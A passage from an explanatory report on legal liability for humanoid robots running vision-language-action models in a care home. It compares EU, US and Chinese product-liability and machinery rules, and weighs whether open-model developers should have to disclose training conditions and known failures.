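The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured resident can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when one seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively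 difficult to prove.

The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and a VLA could be such a component. Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person. NVIDIA's "own risk and sole responsibility" wording therefore wouldn't stop a resident's claim, though it might affect how the companies divide the cost.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a VLA for free would usually qualify for the exemption. A chip maker that gives away a model and sells the computers that run it is harder to classify. The directive is too new for any court to have decided this question for a VLA.

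The United States has no comparable federal check before a workplace humanoid goes on sale. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. This protects the care home's staff, but an injured resident would usually have to sue under state law. Voluntary standards supply the technical detail. One is R15.08, a three-part American standard for industrial mobile robots. According to ANSI, its 2026 part sets out users' responsibilities. Like most of the ISO standards, R15.08 is written for industry.

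China's Civil Code also makes producers liable for harm from defective products. Its Product Quality Law excuses a producer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the science and technology available when the product went into circulation. The EU directive has a similar defence, though member states may restrict it. Such defences could matter for VLAs, whose makers often can't list everything their models depend on. Neither Chinese law specifies how to divide responsibility for a fine-tuned model.

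### What each party owes in the care home

| Party | Main duties under EU law | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Few under machinery law, unless it supplies the model as a safety component. It can be liable for a defective component. | Whether a free model from a commercial company is exempt from liability |
| Robot maker | A manufacturer's full duties for a complete machine, or assembly instructions and a narrower declaration for a partly completed one | Whether a humanoid without task software is complete |
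| Integrator | A manufacturer's full duties if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it | When fine-tuning requires enough new protection to count |
| Care home | Risk assessment and training for its staff, and use within the instructions. It takes on a manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies the robot itself. | How far it can rely on instructions for a robot that accepts any request |

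Authorities may also struggle to inspect the finished robot. They can ask the manufacturer for source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as something people can understand, and most of a VLA's behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody can read like code. They may therefore have to rely on test results and on logs of software versions, which manufacturers must enable for five years after each upload of safety software.

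### Should developers of open models have to disclose more?

The argument for a duty to disclose is that only the developer knows what data the model was trained on and where it failed in the developer's tests. The developer could publish this once for everyone who builds on the model. Otherwise, each team that fine-tunes the model has to rediscover the same weaknesses, and some will do so only after an accident.

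The opposing view is that responsibility belongs with the integrator, which chooses the use, can test the whole robot and is paid for the result. The developer has never seen the care home and can't judge whether a wet floor or a resident's tremor makes the robot dangerous. A list of known limits might also lead a careless integrator to assume there are no others. Documentation costs money too, which could discourage small research groups from publishing their models.

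These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Only the integrator can assess the use, but it can do so much better if it knows the heights of the training cameras and whether any recordings showed people nearby. A duty to report such facts wouldn't require the developer to assess any particular kitchen. The burden on small groups is a reason to keep the required report short, or to require it only from larger companies.

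EU legislators took a middle position in Article 25. Suppliers of AI for high-risk systems must agree in writing to provide the necessary information, but those who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The original provider's separate duty to share known failure modes does not apply if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. No court has decided whether a VLA counts as a general-purpose model, or whether a disclaimer like NVIDIA's is clear enough to remove that duty.

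Since none of this applies directly to machinery, a humanoid integrator has to obtain the information by contract. A company that pays for a model can insist on a list of training conditions and known failures. A company that downloads a free model usually has nobody to negotiate with, so it has to choose a model whose developer already publishes this information, or test the robot as though nothing were known about the model's training.
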